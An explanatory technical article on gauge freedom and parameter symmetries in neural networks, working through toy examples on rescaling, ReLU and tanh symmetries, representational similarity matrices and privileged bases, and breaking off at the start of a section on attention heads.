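# Gauge freedom and symmetry in the hidden representations of neural networks

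## What it means for coordinates to be arbitrary

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix and then applies a fixed nonlinear function to each number in the result. The matrix entries are the network's weights, and training adjusts them until the outputs are good. The list of numbers the network computes at one layer for one input is its hidden representation of that input, written h. If the list has d entries, h is a vector in d-dimensional space, and each entry is one of its coordinates.

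Some of the geometry of the hidden space is a fact about the network, but much of it is a convention, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. One can often rotate or stretch the hidden vectors, adjust the weights to match, and get a network that gives the same output for every input. People who study trained networks often treat this geometry as a fact about the network when they measure the angle between the vectors for two words, look for a direction that separates true statements from false ones, or test what a single coordinate responds to.

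A neural network's function is the rule that takes inputs to outputs, and a parameterisation is one particular setting of all its weights. Many parameterisations can compute the same function. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) attributes a significant part of this redundancy to symmetries, which are transformations of the weights that leave the function unchanged.

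### The idea in physics

Physicists call this kind of redundancy gauge freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gauge Theories in Physics* (2025) gives an early example from electrostatics. The electric potential assigns to each point an energy per unit of charge, and the force on a charged particle depends only on how the potential changes from one point to the next. Adding ten volts everywhere therefore changes no force. James Clerk Maxwell illustrated this with an experiment of Michael Faraday's. Charging the outside of a hollow metal vessel raises the potential of everything inside but has no physical effect on the contents, whereas raising the temperature inside would burn them. Maxwell concluded that the potential was "a mere scientific concept".

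The word "gauge" comes from Hermann Weyl, who in 1918 proposed a theory in which one must choose a measuring scale, or gauge, at every point of space and time, and in which the laws do not depend on the choice. The theory failed on empirical grounds, but physicists kept the word. *Gauge Invariance through Gauge Fixing* (Wallace 2024) sets out and assumes the standard reading, on which two descriptions that differ by a gauge transformation describe the same physical state, with some exceptions at the boundary of space.

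Neural networks have a similar redundancy to electromagnetism, but the resemblance is limited. In electromagnetism the transformation can vary from point to point, whereas here one matrix usually acts on the hidden vectors of all inputs. The history of electromagnetism also shows why one needs a full list of what a quantity affects before calling it redundant. The potentials looked dispensable by the end of the nineteenth century, since Oliver Heaviside and Heinrich Hertz had rewritten Maxwell's equations without them. But in 1959 Aharonov and Bohm predicted that charged particles passing around a shielded magnet would shift their interference pattern even though the field strength outside the shield is zero, an effect that the field strength there cannot account for alone.

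Machine learning researchers also use the word "symmetry" when they discuss networks built to respect symmetries of their input data, and changes in a representation that come from transforming the inputs, as in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026). Those uses are separate from the arbitrariness of coordinates discussed here.

### A network small enough to do by hand

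Take a network whose input x is a pair of numbers. Its first layer multiplies x by a 2-by-2 matrix W₁, giving h = W₁x, and its output is the single number wh, where the readout w is a row of two weights. The network has no nonlinear function yet. Let W₁ be the identity matrix, so that h = x, and let w = (2, 3). The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) then have hidden representations h₁ = (1, 0) and h₂ = (0, 1), and outputs 2 and 3.

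We can now choose an invertible matrix, such as D = [[1, 1], [0, 1]] (written row by row), whose inverse is D⁻¹ = [[1, −1], [0, 1]], and replace W₁ by DW₁ and w by wD⁻¹. The hidden vectors become Dh₁ = (1, 0) and Dh₂ = (1, 1), and the readout becomes (2, −2 + 3) = (2, 1). The outputs are 2·1 + 1·0 = 2 and 2·1 + 1·1 = 3, as before. The output is also unchanged for every other input, because (wD⁻¹)(Dh) = wh. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, states this rule for any hidden vector with a linear readout.

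The transformation changes the angle between h₁ and h₂. A common measure of similarity between two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. For h₁ and h₂, the cosine was 0 before the transformation, because they were perpendicular, and is 1/√2 (about 0.71) after it. Someone who read cosine as similarity of meaning would conclude that the two inputs are unrelated in the first network and fairly similar in the second, even though both networks give the same output for every input.

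In group theory, a group is a set of transformations that one can chain together and undo without leaving the set. The invertible d-by-d matrices form the group GL(d), which contains the smaller group O(d) of rotations and reflections. For the toy network the group is GL(2), since any invertible D would have worked. The orbit of a parameterisation is everything the group can turn it into, which here is all pairs of a first layer D and a readout (2, 3)D⁻¹. An invariant is a quantity with the same value everywhere on an orbit. The output for a given input is an invariant, but the cosine between h₁ and h₂ can change with D.

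Orbits can account for much of the dimension of weight space. The toy network has six weights and D has four free entries, so four of the six dimensions are redundant. The remaining two are the entries of the product wW₁ = (2, 3), which determine the function. Treating each orbit as one point gives the quotient, which here is the plane of possible products wW₁, as long as W₁ is invertible. Wallace calls a description complete if any two states that share it are gauge-equivalent. The first output, 2, is invariant but not complete, because inequivalent networks can share it. The pair (2, 3) is both invariant and complete.

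Without the condition on W₁, two networks can compute the same function even though no invertible D turns one into the other. For example, a network with W₁ the identity and w = (0, 0) outputs zero for every input, and so does a network whose six weights are all zero, but no invertible D relates them. So a group can account for much of the redundancy without accounting for all of it. Zhao and colleagues call parameters identifiable up to a group when the group connects every pair of parameterisations that compute the same function. More loosely, something is identifiable from given evidence, up to a group, if the evidence determines it except for that group's transformations.

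Networks that compute the same function can still differ in ways one might care about, such as their sensitivity to noise. Adding independent noise of variance 1 to each hidden coordinate gives an output variance of 2² + 3² = 13 in the first network and 2² + 1² = 5 in the second. This is a toy version of the Aharonov–Bohm lesson. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) similarly uses function-preserving weight changes to compare the computational trade-offs of networks that share an input-output map but differ in their hidden representations.

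Gauge fixing means adopting a rule that picks one member of each orbit. For the toy network, one such rule is "choose D so that W₁ becomes the identity". Whitening, which rescales hidden vectors to have equal spread in every direction, is a common partial rule. Wallace argues that it is a mistake to dismiss anything computed after such a choice as an artefact of it. The statement "in this gauge, the quantity has this value" is itself invariant, because gauge-equivalent descriptions become identical once they are in the same gauge.

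That seems right, but not every such statement is informative. In the gauge where W₁ is the identity, every network on the orbit has the readout (2, 3), which gives both outputs. The cosine between h₁ and h₂ in this gauge is also invariant, but it is uninformative because the gauge choice makes it 0 for any network with an invertible first layer.

### Reading directions and writing directions

The dot product makes it easy to confuse two uses of vectors in the hidden space. A writing direction is a vector v that a person or a layer adds to h. Steering vectors, which people add to a language model's hidden representations to change its behaviour, are writing directions. A reading direction is a linear function w that takes h to a number, such as the function learned by a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a property from h. The terms "reading" and "writing" come from *A Mathematical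 Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which describes each layer of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, as reading from a shared running sum of vectors and writing its result back into it.

When a change of coordinates turns h into Dh, a vector v that is added to h must change the same way, so it becomes Dv. The row vector w becomes wD⁻¹, which keeps the number wh the same.

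In the toy network, let v = h₁ − h₂ = (1, −1). Adding v to any hidden vector changes the output by wv = 2 − 3 = −1. After the transformation, v becomes Dv = (0, −1) and the readout becomes wD⁻¹ = (2, 1), so the change in output is still −1. The cosine between the readout and v, however, changes from −1/(√13·√2), about −0.20, to −1/√5, about −0.45. In general (wD⁻¹)(Dv) = wv, so the product of a reading direction and a writing direction is invariant. The dot product of two writing directions or two reading directions generally changes, because the transformation does not cancel.

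This matters when someone uses a vector of one type as if it were the other. Suppose an experimenter tries to raise the output by adding the readout's own entries to the hidden vector. In the original network that means adding (2, 3), which raises the output by 13. In the transformed network it means adding (2, 1), which raises the output by 5. In the original coordinates, the second intervention adds D⁻¹(2, 1) = (1, 1), which points in a different direction from (2, 3). The same recipe therefore gives different interventions even though the two networks compute the same function. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) explains that a probe belongs to the dual space, the space of linear functions on hidden vectors, and that adding it to a hidden vector is valid only if the geometry is Euclidean.

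The conversion requires an inner product, or metric, which is a rule that assigns lengths and angles. Any symmetric matrix G with positive eigenvalues defines one, with the product of u and v given by uᵀGv. The usual dot product is the case where G is the identity. As Cain points out, measuring the cosine after applying D is equivalent to measuring it beforehand with G = DᵀD. In the example, DᵀD = [[1, 1], [1, 2]], so h₁ and h₂ have a product of 1 and lengths of 1 and √2, which makes their cosine 0.71. Keeping the original metric, which becomes (DDᵀ)⁻¹ = [[1, −1], [−1, 2]] in the new coordinates, gives a cosine of 0 again.

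The angle between two hidden vectors has a meaning only relative to a metric, and in the linear network the function alone does not determine the metric. It has to come from somewhere else, perhaps from the spread of the data or from a theory of what similarity should mean. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2023), for instance, proposes a "causal inner product" for language models in place of the usual dot product.

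### Symmetries and re-descriptions

So far the network has no nonlinear function between W₁ and w, so DW₁ is just another 2-by-2 matrix. The result is a network with the same architecture but different weights. This transformation is an architecture-preserving symmetry.

We now apply a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, after the first layer, so that h = ReLU(W₁x). We keep W₁ as the identity and w = (2, 3). The input (1, −1) then has the hidden representation (1, 0) and the output 2. If we replace W₁ by DW₁ and w by wD⁻¹ as before, the first layer gives (0, −1), the ReLU turns this into (0, 0), and the output is 0, so the function has changed. No other first-layer matrix can produce the transformed representation Dh, because its first coordinate would have to equal ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂). The graph of that sum bends along two lines in the plane of inputs, while the graph of a single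 ReLU unit bends along only one.

One can still apply D after the ReLU, use D·ReLU(W₁x) as the hidden representation, and replace the readout w with wD⁻¹. Every output stays the same, but the architecture does not include the extra matrix D. This change re-describes the network by writing h in different coordinates, and does not produce another network of the same kind.

In practice, the difference affects how much computation a model needs to run. *PrismQuant* (2026) rotates a language model's internal numbers to prepare them for storage at low precision. It builds one rotation, that of the running sum shared by the transformer's layers, entirely into the weights ahead of time. Other rotations remain as extra operations that the model has to carry out whenever it runs.

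A symmetry and a re-description support arguments of different strength. If D is a symmetry, training could in principle have produced either parameterisation, so a claim that holds in only one of them needs support from something other than the function and the architecture. If D is only a re-description, the ReLU still acts in the original coordinates, so the existence of other coordinates is no reason to doubt a structure found along those axes.

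One can insert any invertible map after h, however curved, and undo it just before the readout. Curved maps do not keep straight lines straight, so if every such re-description were allowed, there would be no such thing as a direction. The natural reason to allow only matrices is that a linear readout can absorb D⁻¹ but not a curved inverse. This is a decent reason, and it underlies Cain's claim that representations are defined only up to GL(d), but it concerns only what comes after h. If h comes out of a ReLU, what comes before h restricts the allowed maps much further.

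The group also depends on which weights are free to change. If we freeze the readout of the linear network at (2, 3), the only matrices still allowed are those with (2, 3)D = (2, 3). These form a two-dimensional family instead of a four-dimensional one, and the D of the example is not among them. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) relies on the same effect in a transformer. Its intervention rotates the hidden vectors between layers, which would have no effect if the neighbouring weights could change to cancel the rotation. The paper therefore freezes the unembedding, the matrix that turns the last hidden vector into a score for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word).

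### Privileged axes

A privileged basis is a set of axes that the architecture or the training process treats differently from other axes. The toy network with a ReLU has one, because the ReLU acts on each coordinate separately. (Some freedom remains even there, such as swapping the two hidden units along with their weights.) The linear version's architecture privileges no axes. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) explains the difference with word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words. Applying a random invertible matrix M to the embeddings and M⁻¹ to the weights that follow gives an identical model with completely different coordinates, so there is no reason to expect a single coordinate to mean something. The paper adds that a privileged basis is only a minimal condition for asking what a coordinate means. Even when a network has one, the features it represents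 often do not line up with the privileged axes.

Training can favour one parameterisation over another even when both compute the same function. In the linear toy network, the sum of the squared weights is 2 + 13 = 15 before the transformation and 3 + 5 = 8 after it. Many training procedures penalise this sum and so favour the second network. But rotating or reflecting the hidden space leaves the sum unchanged, so the penalty only reduces the freedom from GL(2) to O(2) and does not single out a set of axes.

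Training can single out axes only if some part of it handles coordinates one at a time. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) examined transformers in which a few coordinates take extremely large values, although the architecture gives almost no reason to favor them. They tentatively attributed this to Adam, a standard training algorithm that rescales each weight's update separately.

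What a single direction can mean in a given part of a network depends on which group acts on the hidden vectors, which quantities that group leaves unchanged, and what, if anything, fixes the axes. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) similarly argues that the popular idea that networks represent concepts as directions is a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations they treat as the same. If the group only reorders the coordinates, it makes sense to ask what one coordinate responds to, although its position in the list is arbitrary. If the group is O(d), individual coordinates are no longer meaningful, but lengths and angles still are. If the group is all of GL(d), lengths and angles also lose their meaning. The group still preserves whether one vector is a linear combination of others, and the number obtained by applying a reading direction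 to a writing direction.

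## One hidden layer of neurons

Adding a ReLU to the toy network removed most of the freedom to mix its hidden coordinates. The remaining freedom depends on the nonlinear function, and we can derive it in a few lines for two common ones.

A network with one hidden layer computes the hidden vector h = σ(W₁x + b), where b is a list of constants called biases and σ applies the same nonlinear function to every entry. A neuron is one entry of h together with the weights into and out of it. Let z = W₁x + b, and suppose that z can take any value. An invertible matrix D is an architecture-preserving symmetry only if a layer of the same kind can compute the transformed vector Dσ(z), which means that Dσ(z) = σ(Ez) for some matrix E.

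### Order, scale and sign

For ReLU, the argument about bends from the toy network applies to every row of this equation. A weighted sum of several ReLUs bends in several places, but a single ReLU bends in only one, so each row of D can have only one nonzero entry. Since D is invertible, the same is true of each column. D can therefore only reorder the neurons and multiply each by a number. That number must be positive because a ReLU never outputs anything negative, and any positive number s works because ReLU(sz) = s·ReLU(z).

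Tanh is an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. If one entry of z grows while the others stay at zero, the left side of a row approaches a single entry of D, and the right side approaches 1 or −1 or stays at 0, so every entry of D is 0, 1 or −1. Two nonzero entries in one row would let the left side approach 2, which tanh cannot reach, so again there is only one per row. Both signs work because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). A tanh layer with three neurons has 6 orderings and 8 choices of sign for each, which gives 48 symmetries. A ReLU layer with three neurons has the same 6 orderings, each with a three-dimensional continuum of scalings.

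Reordering the neurons of a tanh network or flipping their signs rotates or reflects the hidden vectors, which preserves their lengths and the angles between them. Scaling individual ReLU neurons can change both. For example, the hidden vectors (1, 1) and (1, 0) have a cosine of 0.71. Multiplying the first neuron's output by 10 raises the cosine to 0.995, while multiplying the second's by 10 instead lowers it to 0.10. Scaling does not change which inputs switch a neuron on, or the ratio between its responses to two of those inputs.

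### Hidden symmetries

Robert Hecht-Nielsen described the reorderings and sign flips in 1990. In 1992 Héctor Sussmann proved that two minimal tanh networks with one hidden layer compute the same function only if these changes turn one into the other. A network is minimal if no network with fewer neurons computes the same function. According to *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026), later work extended this result to tanh networks of any architecture.

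ReLU took longer, partly because the older proofs relied on a smooth activation function. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, used the kink in the ReLU to classify every symmetry of the one-hidden-layer case. Every network is arbitrarily close to one whose only symmetries are reordering and positive scaling. The exceptions include networks with neurons that have zero outgoing weight, neurons that duplicate each other up to scale, or neurons with no incoming weights, whose output is constant. A less obvious kind of exception comes from the identity ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z.

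Ramakrishnan's example of it has three neurons and two inputs. The first network computes

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + ReLU(−x₁ − 1) + ReLU(−x₂ − 1) − 6,

and the second flips the sign inside every ReLU and changes the last constant to −10. By the identity, each flip changes the output by a linear function of x. The three linear functions add up to −4, which the new constant absorbs, so the networks compute the same function. No reordering or positive scaling turns one into the other, since the neurons of the second switch on exactly where those of the first switch off. The example depends on a coincidence, namely that the incoming weights add up to zero, and a small change to one weight would destroy it.

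The three-neuron network is still a counterexample to a lemma in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023), as *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) acknowledges. The 2023 paper calls any redundancy beyond reordering and positive scaling a "hidden symmetry". According to the lemma, a network has no hidden symmetries if the boundaries at which its neurons switch on intersect in ways that meet certain geometric conditions. The three-neuron network meets these conditions but has a hidden symmetry. The paper's main theorem is that architectures with no layer narrower than the input have a sizeable set of weights without hidden symmetries. This may well be true, but the proof needs a repair because it uses the same lemma.

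Their other findings do not depend on the lemma. They describe four ways in which hidden symmetries arise in networks with several hidden layers:

- A neuron may never switch on, whatever the input, because of what earlier layers can output. Small changes to its weights then have no effect.
- Two neurons in consecutive layers may never be active together, so the weight between them does not matter.
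- A later ReLU may flatten out detail that earlier layers created.
- The vectors reaching a layer may all lie in a lower-dimensional subspace, so that one can tilt the next neuron's boundary without changing its response to any of them.

To see how common this is, Grigsby and colleagues estimated the functional dimension of randomly initialised networks, which is the number of independent ways a small change in the weights can alter the function. They drew 5,000 sets of weights per architecture, with the input as wide as the hidden layers. With three hidden layers of width 5, 10 and 15, the share of networks with the largest possible functional dimension was 25%, 48% and 66%. With five hidden layers, it was 1%, 3% and 5%. This method detects only continuous families of equivalent networks, so it would miss an isolated twin like Ramakrishnan's, and it describes networks before training. Even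 so, many narrow deep networks clearly have symmetries beyond reordering and scaling. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* gives a complete account of the symmetries of deep ReLU networks, some of which involve at least three layers at once.

### Scale and training

Suppose a ReLU neuron has incoming weights (3, 4), no bias and a single outgoing weight of 2. Multiplying the incoming weights by 10 and dividing the outgoing weight by 10 gives (30, 40) and 0.2. For the input (1, 1), the neuron's activation rises from 7 to 70, but its contribution to the output is 14 either way. The length of the incoming weight vector times the outgoing weight is invariant under such rescaling, and here 5·2 = 50·0.2 = 10.

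The two versions train very differently. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to how fast the loss, a measure of the network's error, falls as that weight changes. For the input (1, 1), the derivative of the output is 7 with respect to the outgoing weight and (2, 2) with respect to the incoming weights. The sum of the squares of these derivatives, 49 + 4 + 4 = 57, determines how far one step of a given size moves the output. After the rescaling, the sum is 4,900.08, about 86 times as large. With a squared-error loss and a step size of 0.01, one step would remove roughly 57% of the first network's error but would make the second network's output far overshoot its target. The same sum also measures how much the output varies when a little independent noise is added to every weight.

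In gradient flow, the idealised version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the scaling symmetry produces a conserved quantity. Let w be the incoming weights, a the outgoing weight and L the loss. Because L(sw, a/s) does not depend on s, its derivative at s = 1 is zero:

w·∂L/∂w − a·∂L/∂a = 0.

Gradient flow changes w at the rate −∂L/∂w and a at the rate −∂L/∂a. So |w|² − a² changes at the rate −2(w·∂L/∂w − a·∂L/∂a), which is zero. In the example, the difference stays at 25 − 4 = 21 throughout training. Grigsby and colleagues credit Kunin and colleagues (2021) with the general argument that symmetries of the loss come with conserved quantities of this kind.

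The conserved quantity, |w|² − a², varies along the orbit. It is 21 for the original neuron and 2,499.96 for the rescaled one, so it measures the neuron's position on the orbit, and a trained network still depends on the scale at which training began. In practice the conservation is only approximate. A step of finite size η changes the quantity by η²(|∂L/∂w|² − (∂L/∂a)²), and a penalty of (λ/2)(|w|² + a²) on the weights makes it decay exponentially at the rate 2λ.

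Once the difference reaches zero, the incoming and outgoing weights have equal norms, and the sum of squared weights is the smallest on the orbit. Scaling the example by s gives a sum of 25s² + 4/s², which is lowest at s² = 2/5, where both terms equal 10. Both norms are then √10, about 3.16, and the sum has fallen from 29 to 20. Choosing this point for every neuron is a gauge fixing that removes the freedom of scale, so only the order of the neurons can still change.

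*Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks* (Terin, 2026) turns the rule into a penalty added to the training loss. The penalty is the average over neurons of the squared difference between the logarithms of the two norms. It is about 0.84 for the neuron with weights (3, 4) and 2, and about 30 for its rescaled version. Terin tested it on a small regression problem with 20 hidden neurons. A weak penalty made almost no difference to the validation error (0.516 against 0.517), and a strong one raised it to 0.63. At the highest learning rate, training was unstable without the penalty and stable with it, but the unpenalised networks still had the lower error (0.52 against 0.57). The experiment therefore supports the claim that drift along the orbits contributes to instability, but gives little reason to use the penalty.

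### Spare neurons in linear networks

Reordering and rescaling keep the number of neurons fixed. There is much more freedom when a layer has more neurons than its function needs.

Researchers usually describe the resulting geometry with the representational similarity matrix, which has a row and a column for every input. Each entry is the dot product of the hidden vectors for two inputs. Rotating or reflecting the hidden space leaves the matrix unchanged, so it captures the lengths of the hidden vectors and the angles between them, but not the choice of axes. Neuroscientists use it to compare networks with brains, and many indices of similarity between networks depend on the hidden vectors only through this matrix.

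*Not all solutions are created equal* works out how much freedom this matrix has in linear networks with one hidden layer, among all weights that minimise the training error. Without further requirements, the matrix can be almost anything. For a task in which the network learns the positions of items in a hierarchy, the paper shows an optimal solution whose hidden vectors trace the shape of an elephant. Requiring the overall map from input to output to be as small as possible does not reduce this freedom, because it constrains only the product of the two weight matrices.

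Two other requirements do make the similarity matrix unique. The first is to minimise the sum of all squared weights. The second is to minimise the same sum with the squared first-layer weights replaced by the squared hidden activations. Either one determines the hidden vectors up to a rotation or reflection, but the two generally give different matrices. In the hierarchy task, minimising activations gives a matrix that mirrors the hierarchy, while minimising weights gives one that mixes the hierarchy with the statistics of the inputs. The natural geometry of a function therefore still depends on what one chooses to minimise.

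Robustness to noise in the weights could explain why a network would end up at either solution. With such noise, the expected error grows with the squared activations plus the squared outgoing weights, a general form of the 57 computed above, so the solutions that minimise this sum are the most robust. Performance on new data and robustness to input noise can't explain it, because both depend only on the product of the weight matrices.

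The paper also tested ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden neurons, trained to recognise handwritten digits. It reshaped the hidden activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted class of any training image. This is a weaker condition than preserving the function, but transformations that preserve the function exactly, such as adding neurons with no outgoing weight, also produced similarity matrices unrelated to the task.

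### Spare neurons in nonlinear networks

In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) explain where this freedom comes from when the neurons are nonlinear. Their smallest example is the XOR task, which has four inputs, (±1, ±1). The output should be positive if the two signs differ and negative if they match. They trained 1,000 ReLU networks with two hidden neurons from random initial weights, and 296 reached near-zero loss. These fell into six types, which form two families. The output depends only on x₂ − x₁ in one family and only on x₁ + x₂ in the other.

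Networks A and B are examples of one type from each family. With u = (x₂ − x₁)/√2 and v = (x₁ + x₂)/√2, network A computes 2·ReLU(u) − ReLU(u + √2) + 1/√2, and network B computes ReLU(v + √2) − 2·ReLU(v) − 1/√2. On the four inputs, both give 0.71 or −0.71 with the correct sign, but they are different functions. At (0, 0), for instance, A gives −0.71 and B gives 0.71.

Now add a third neuron to network A. It computes 3·ReLU(v + √2), a scaled copy of a neuron from network B, and its outgoing weight is zero. The function of network A stays exactly the same, but its similarity matrix does not:

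| Pair of inputs | A | B | A with the third neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) and (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) and (−1, 1) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| (−1, −1) and (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (1, −1) and (−1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 18 |
| (1, −1) and (1, 1) | 0 | 4 | 36 |
| (−1, 1) and (1, 1) | 4 | 4 | 40 |

The correlation between the columns for A and B is −0.03. Adding the third neuron raises it to 0.99. This neuron affects no output, so the increase is not evidence that the two networks compute in similar ways.

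The similarity matrix is a sum with one term per neuron, so such changes are easy to follow. If the column vector r lists a neuron's activations for all the inputs, the neuron's term is rrᵀ. Adding a neuron adds a term, duplicating a neuron and giving each copy half the outgoing weight doubles its term, and scaling a neuron by s multiplies its term by s². Theiss and colleagues catalogue the known symmetries of one-hidden-layer networks, including several that look quite different as changes to the weights, and prove that all of them act on the hidden activations through these three operations and their reverses.

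Grouping neurons that switch at the same boundary separates the terms needed to represent the function from the rest. Since ReLU(z) = |z|/2 + z/2, each neuron contributes a bend at its boundary and a linear part. Two neurons that face opposite ways across the same boundary contribute the same kind of bend, but their linear parts have opposite signs. Each neuron's contribution to the bend is the length of its incoming weight vector, including the bias, times its outgoing weight. The sum of these products over the group measures how sharply the function bends at that boundary. If the group contains only the neuron with incoming weights (3, 4) and outgoing weight 2, the sum is 5 × 2 = 10.

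If the total is not zero, every equivalent network must have at least one neuron at that boundary, and such neurons form the essential part of the similarity matrix. Groups whose total is zero and neurons whose output is constant form the auxiliary part. The third neuron of network A is auxiliary. Two ReLU networks are equivalent under the catalogued symmetries exactly when they have the same total at every boundary and the same leftover linear function. Ramakrishnan's pair of networks meets both conditions, because flipping a neuron does not change its bend.

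Even the essential part can vary, because scaling can give each of its terms any positive weight. A wider layer can also have more auxiliary terms. Theiss and colleagues prove that the range of correlations attainable between the similarity matrix and a fixed reference, such as recordings from a brain, without changing the function grows with every added neuron until it reaches a limit that is the same for every function. If no input is an affine combination of the others (a weighted sum whose weights sum to one), which is typical for a modest number of images, the attainable correlations come arbitrarily close to both −1 and 1. For P inputs this takes at most P(P − 1)/2 − 1 neurons beyond the minimum, or 4,949 for 100 images.

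These are statements about which networks exist, and training might never find the strange ones.

### When minimum norm restores a unique geometry

As in the linear case, choosing the equivalent network with the smallest sum of squared weights can remove the freedom. The auxiliary terms disappear because they add to this sum without changing the function. Each boundary's weight in the similarity matrix becomes the size of its total, so features count in proportion to their contribution to the function. For the neuron with weights (3, 4) and 2, the smallest sum occurs at the balanced point, where both norms are √10. The neuron's total is 10, and its squared weights add up to 20, twice the total.

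Two identical neurons with outgoing weights of 1 and −1 cancel each other, but both can be balanced, so balance alone would not remove them. Removing such a pair requires minimisation across the whole layer.

The result holds under two conditions. First, the neurons at the essential boundaries must be able to reproduce the function's linear part without partly cancelling each other. The function 6·ReLU(x) − 5·ReLU(−x) violates this condition. Its slope is 6 on the right and 5 on the left, so the bend at zero is only 1, and the two neurons need outgoing weights of opposite sign to produce the large slope common to both sides. Second, there must be only one way to divide each total between neurons facing in opposite directions. For ReLU, this second condition holds if the linear functions associated with the essential boundaries are linearly independent. All six types of XOR network satisfy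 both conditions, so each has a single minimum-norm geometry at any width of two or more.

Minimising the hidden activations instead of the first-layer weights can fail. If a neuron outputs zero on every input in the sample, one can keep scaling up its incoming weights and shrinking its outgoing weight, and the sum keeps falling without reaching a minimum.

Ordinary training may not get near the minimum, although weight penalties push in that direction, and gradient flow from small initial weights keeps each neuron close to balance because the conserved difference starts near zero. Theiss and colleagues do not test their theory on large trained networks. They also state two limits on its scope. It covers only one hidden layer, so it leaves out redundancy between layers, such as the subspace mechanism described by Grigsby and colleagues. They also do not claim that their catalogue includes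 every network that computes a given function. This second gap looks small for ReLU, because two networks that compute the same function on all inputs must bend in the same places by the same amounts, and Ramakrishnan's classification gives much the same list of symmetries.

### Whether representations line up with the axes

*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (Bird, 2025) tests whether training aligns representations with the directions that an activation function privileges, by changing those directions. Bird trained small autoencoders, which learn to reproduce an image after passing it through a narrower layer. They used a version of tanh that acts along a chosen set of directions instead of the coordinate axes, for example 48 directions in a layer of 24 neurons. To isolate the effect, Bird avoided other components that might favour particular axes, including normalisation and the Adam optimiser.

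The measurement rotates a cone through the plane spanned by two of the special directions and calculates the share of hidden vectors inside it at each angle. After training, this share rose and fell in step with the special directions, reaching about 90% in some planes and staying near zero in many others. There was no such pattern before training. When the activation function favoured directions other than the ordinary coordinate axes, the hidden vectors did not line up with those axes. The layer under study had no activation function before it, so the clustering was not simply a result of tanh limiting each value to between -1 and 1. The function applied afterwards must have shaped the earlier weights during training.

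In a second set of experiments, *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (Bird, 2025) compared ordinary tanh with an "isotropic" tanh that has no special directions. The isotropic version applies tanh to the length of the whole vector and keeps its direction. It commutes with every rotation and reflection, so it enlarges the layer's symmetry group from signed reorderings to O(d). In autoencoders with an 18-neuron layer, trained on small colour photographs, ordinary tanh led to tight clusters, mostly on the axes or on the diagonals between them, while isotropic tanh led to smoother and rounder distributions. A variant of ReLU showed a similar contrast.

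This is fairly good evidence that the activation function can cause the alignment, since nothing else differed between the two conditions. But the autoencoders were small, and the main comparison used five networks per condition. The plots can also show faint spurious hot spots along the measurement axes, which Bird checked for by rotating those axes. In a deeper autoencoder, some clusters also appeared with isotropic tanh, but not along the axes. So networks can form clusters without privileged axes, and the activation function mainly influences where they form.

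### What can be said about one neuron

In a ReLU layer of fixed width, the set of inputs that switch a neuron on is well defined, and so is the ratio of its responses to two inputs. We can compare its response strength with another neuron's only after fixing the scale. In a tanh layer, we can make this comparison without fixing a scale, but whether a neuron's activation rises or falls to signal a property is arbitrary.

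A neuron can be well defined in this sense without being meaningful. A neuron with random incoming weights has just as definite a boundary as one that detects faces. Bird's clusters on the diagonals are another reason for caution, because a vector on a diagonal involves several neurons at once.

A neuron can also respond to something meaningful without contributing to the function. The third neuron in network A reliably tracks x₁ + x₂, but its outgoing weight is zero, so deleting it changes no output. Neurons that cancel each other are harder to spot. If two neurons both have incoming weights (3, 4) and their outgoing weights are 2 and −2, deleting either one alone changes the output, but deleting both does not. To find the effect of such neurons on the output, one has to sum the contributions of all the neurons that share a boundary.

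## The attention head

A ReLU or tanh layer has little gauge freedom because its nonlinear function acts on one coordinate at a time. An attention head's nonlinear function acts on numbers computed from whole vectors, so one can mix coordinates inside the head as freely as in the linear toy network.

### What a head computes

A transformer holds one vector for each token of a text, and attention moves information between tokens. Papers on attention usually write vectors as rows and put matrices to their right, so let the row x_i, with d entries, be the vector for token i. A head has four weight matrices, including the query matrix W_Q and the key matrix W_K, which each have d rows and d_k columns. They give token i a query q_i = x_iW_Q and a key k_i = x_iW_K. The dot product of q_i and k_j, divided by √d_k, scores how strongly token i should draw on token j. The softmax function exponentiates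 the scores of token i and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives positive weights a_ij that add up to 1.

The value matrix W_V, with d_v columns, and the output matrix W_O, with d_v rows, determine what token i receives. The head computes a value v_j = x_jW_V for each token j, averages these values with the weights a_ij, and multiplies the average by W_O to get a vector with d entries again. A layer runs several heads in parallel and adds their outputs. In the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, d is 768 and each of the 12 layers has 12 heads with d_k = d_v = 64.

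Substituting the definitions gives

score of token j for token i = x_i(W_QW_Kᵀ)x_jᵀ / √d_k,

output for token i = Σ_j a_ij x_j(W_VW_O).

The four matrices affect the output only through the two products in brackets.

### Two cancellations

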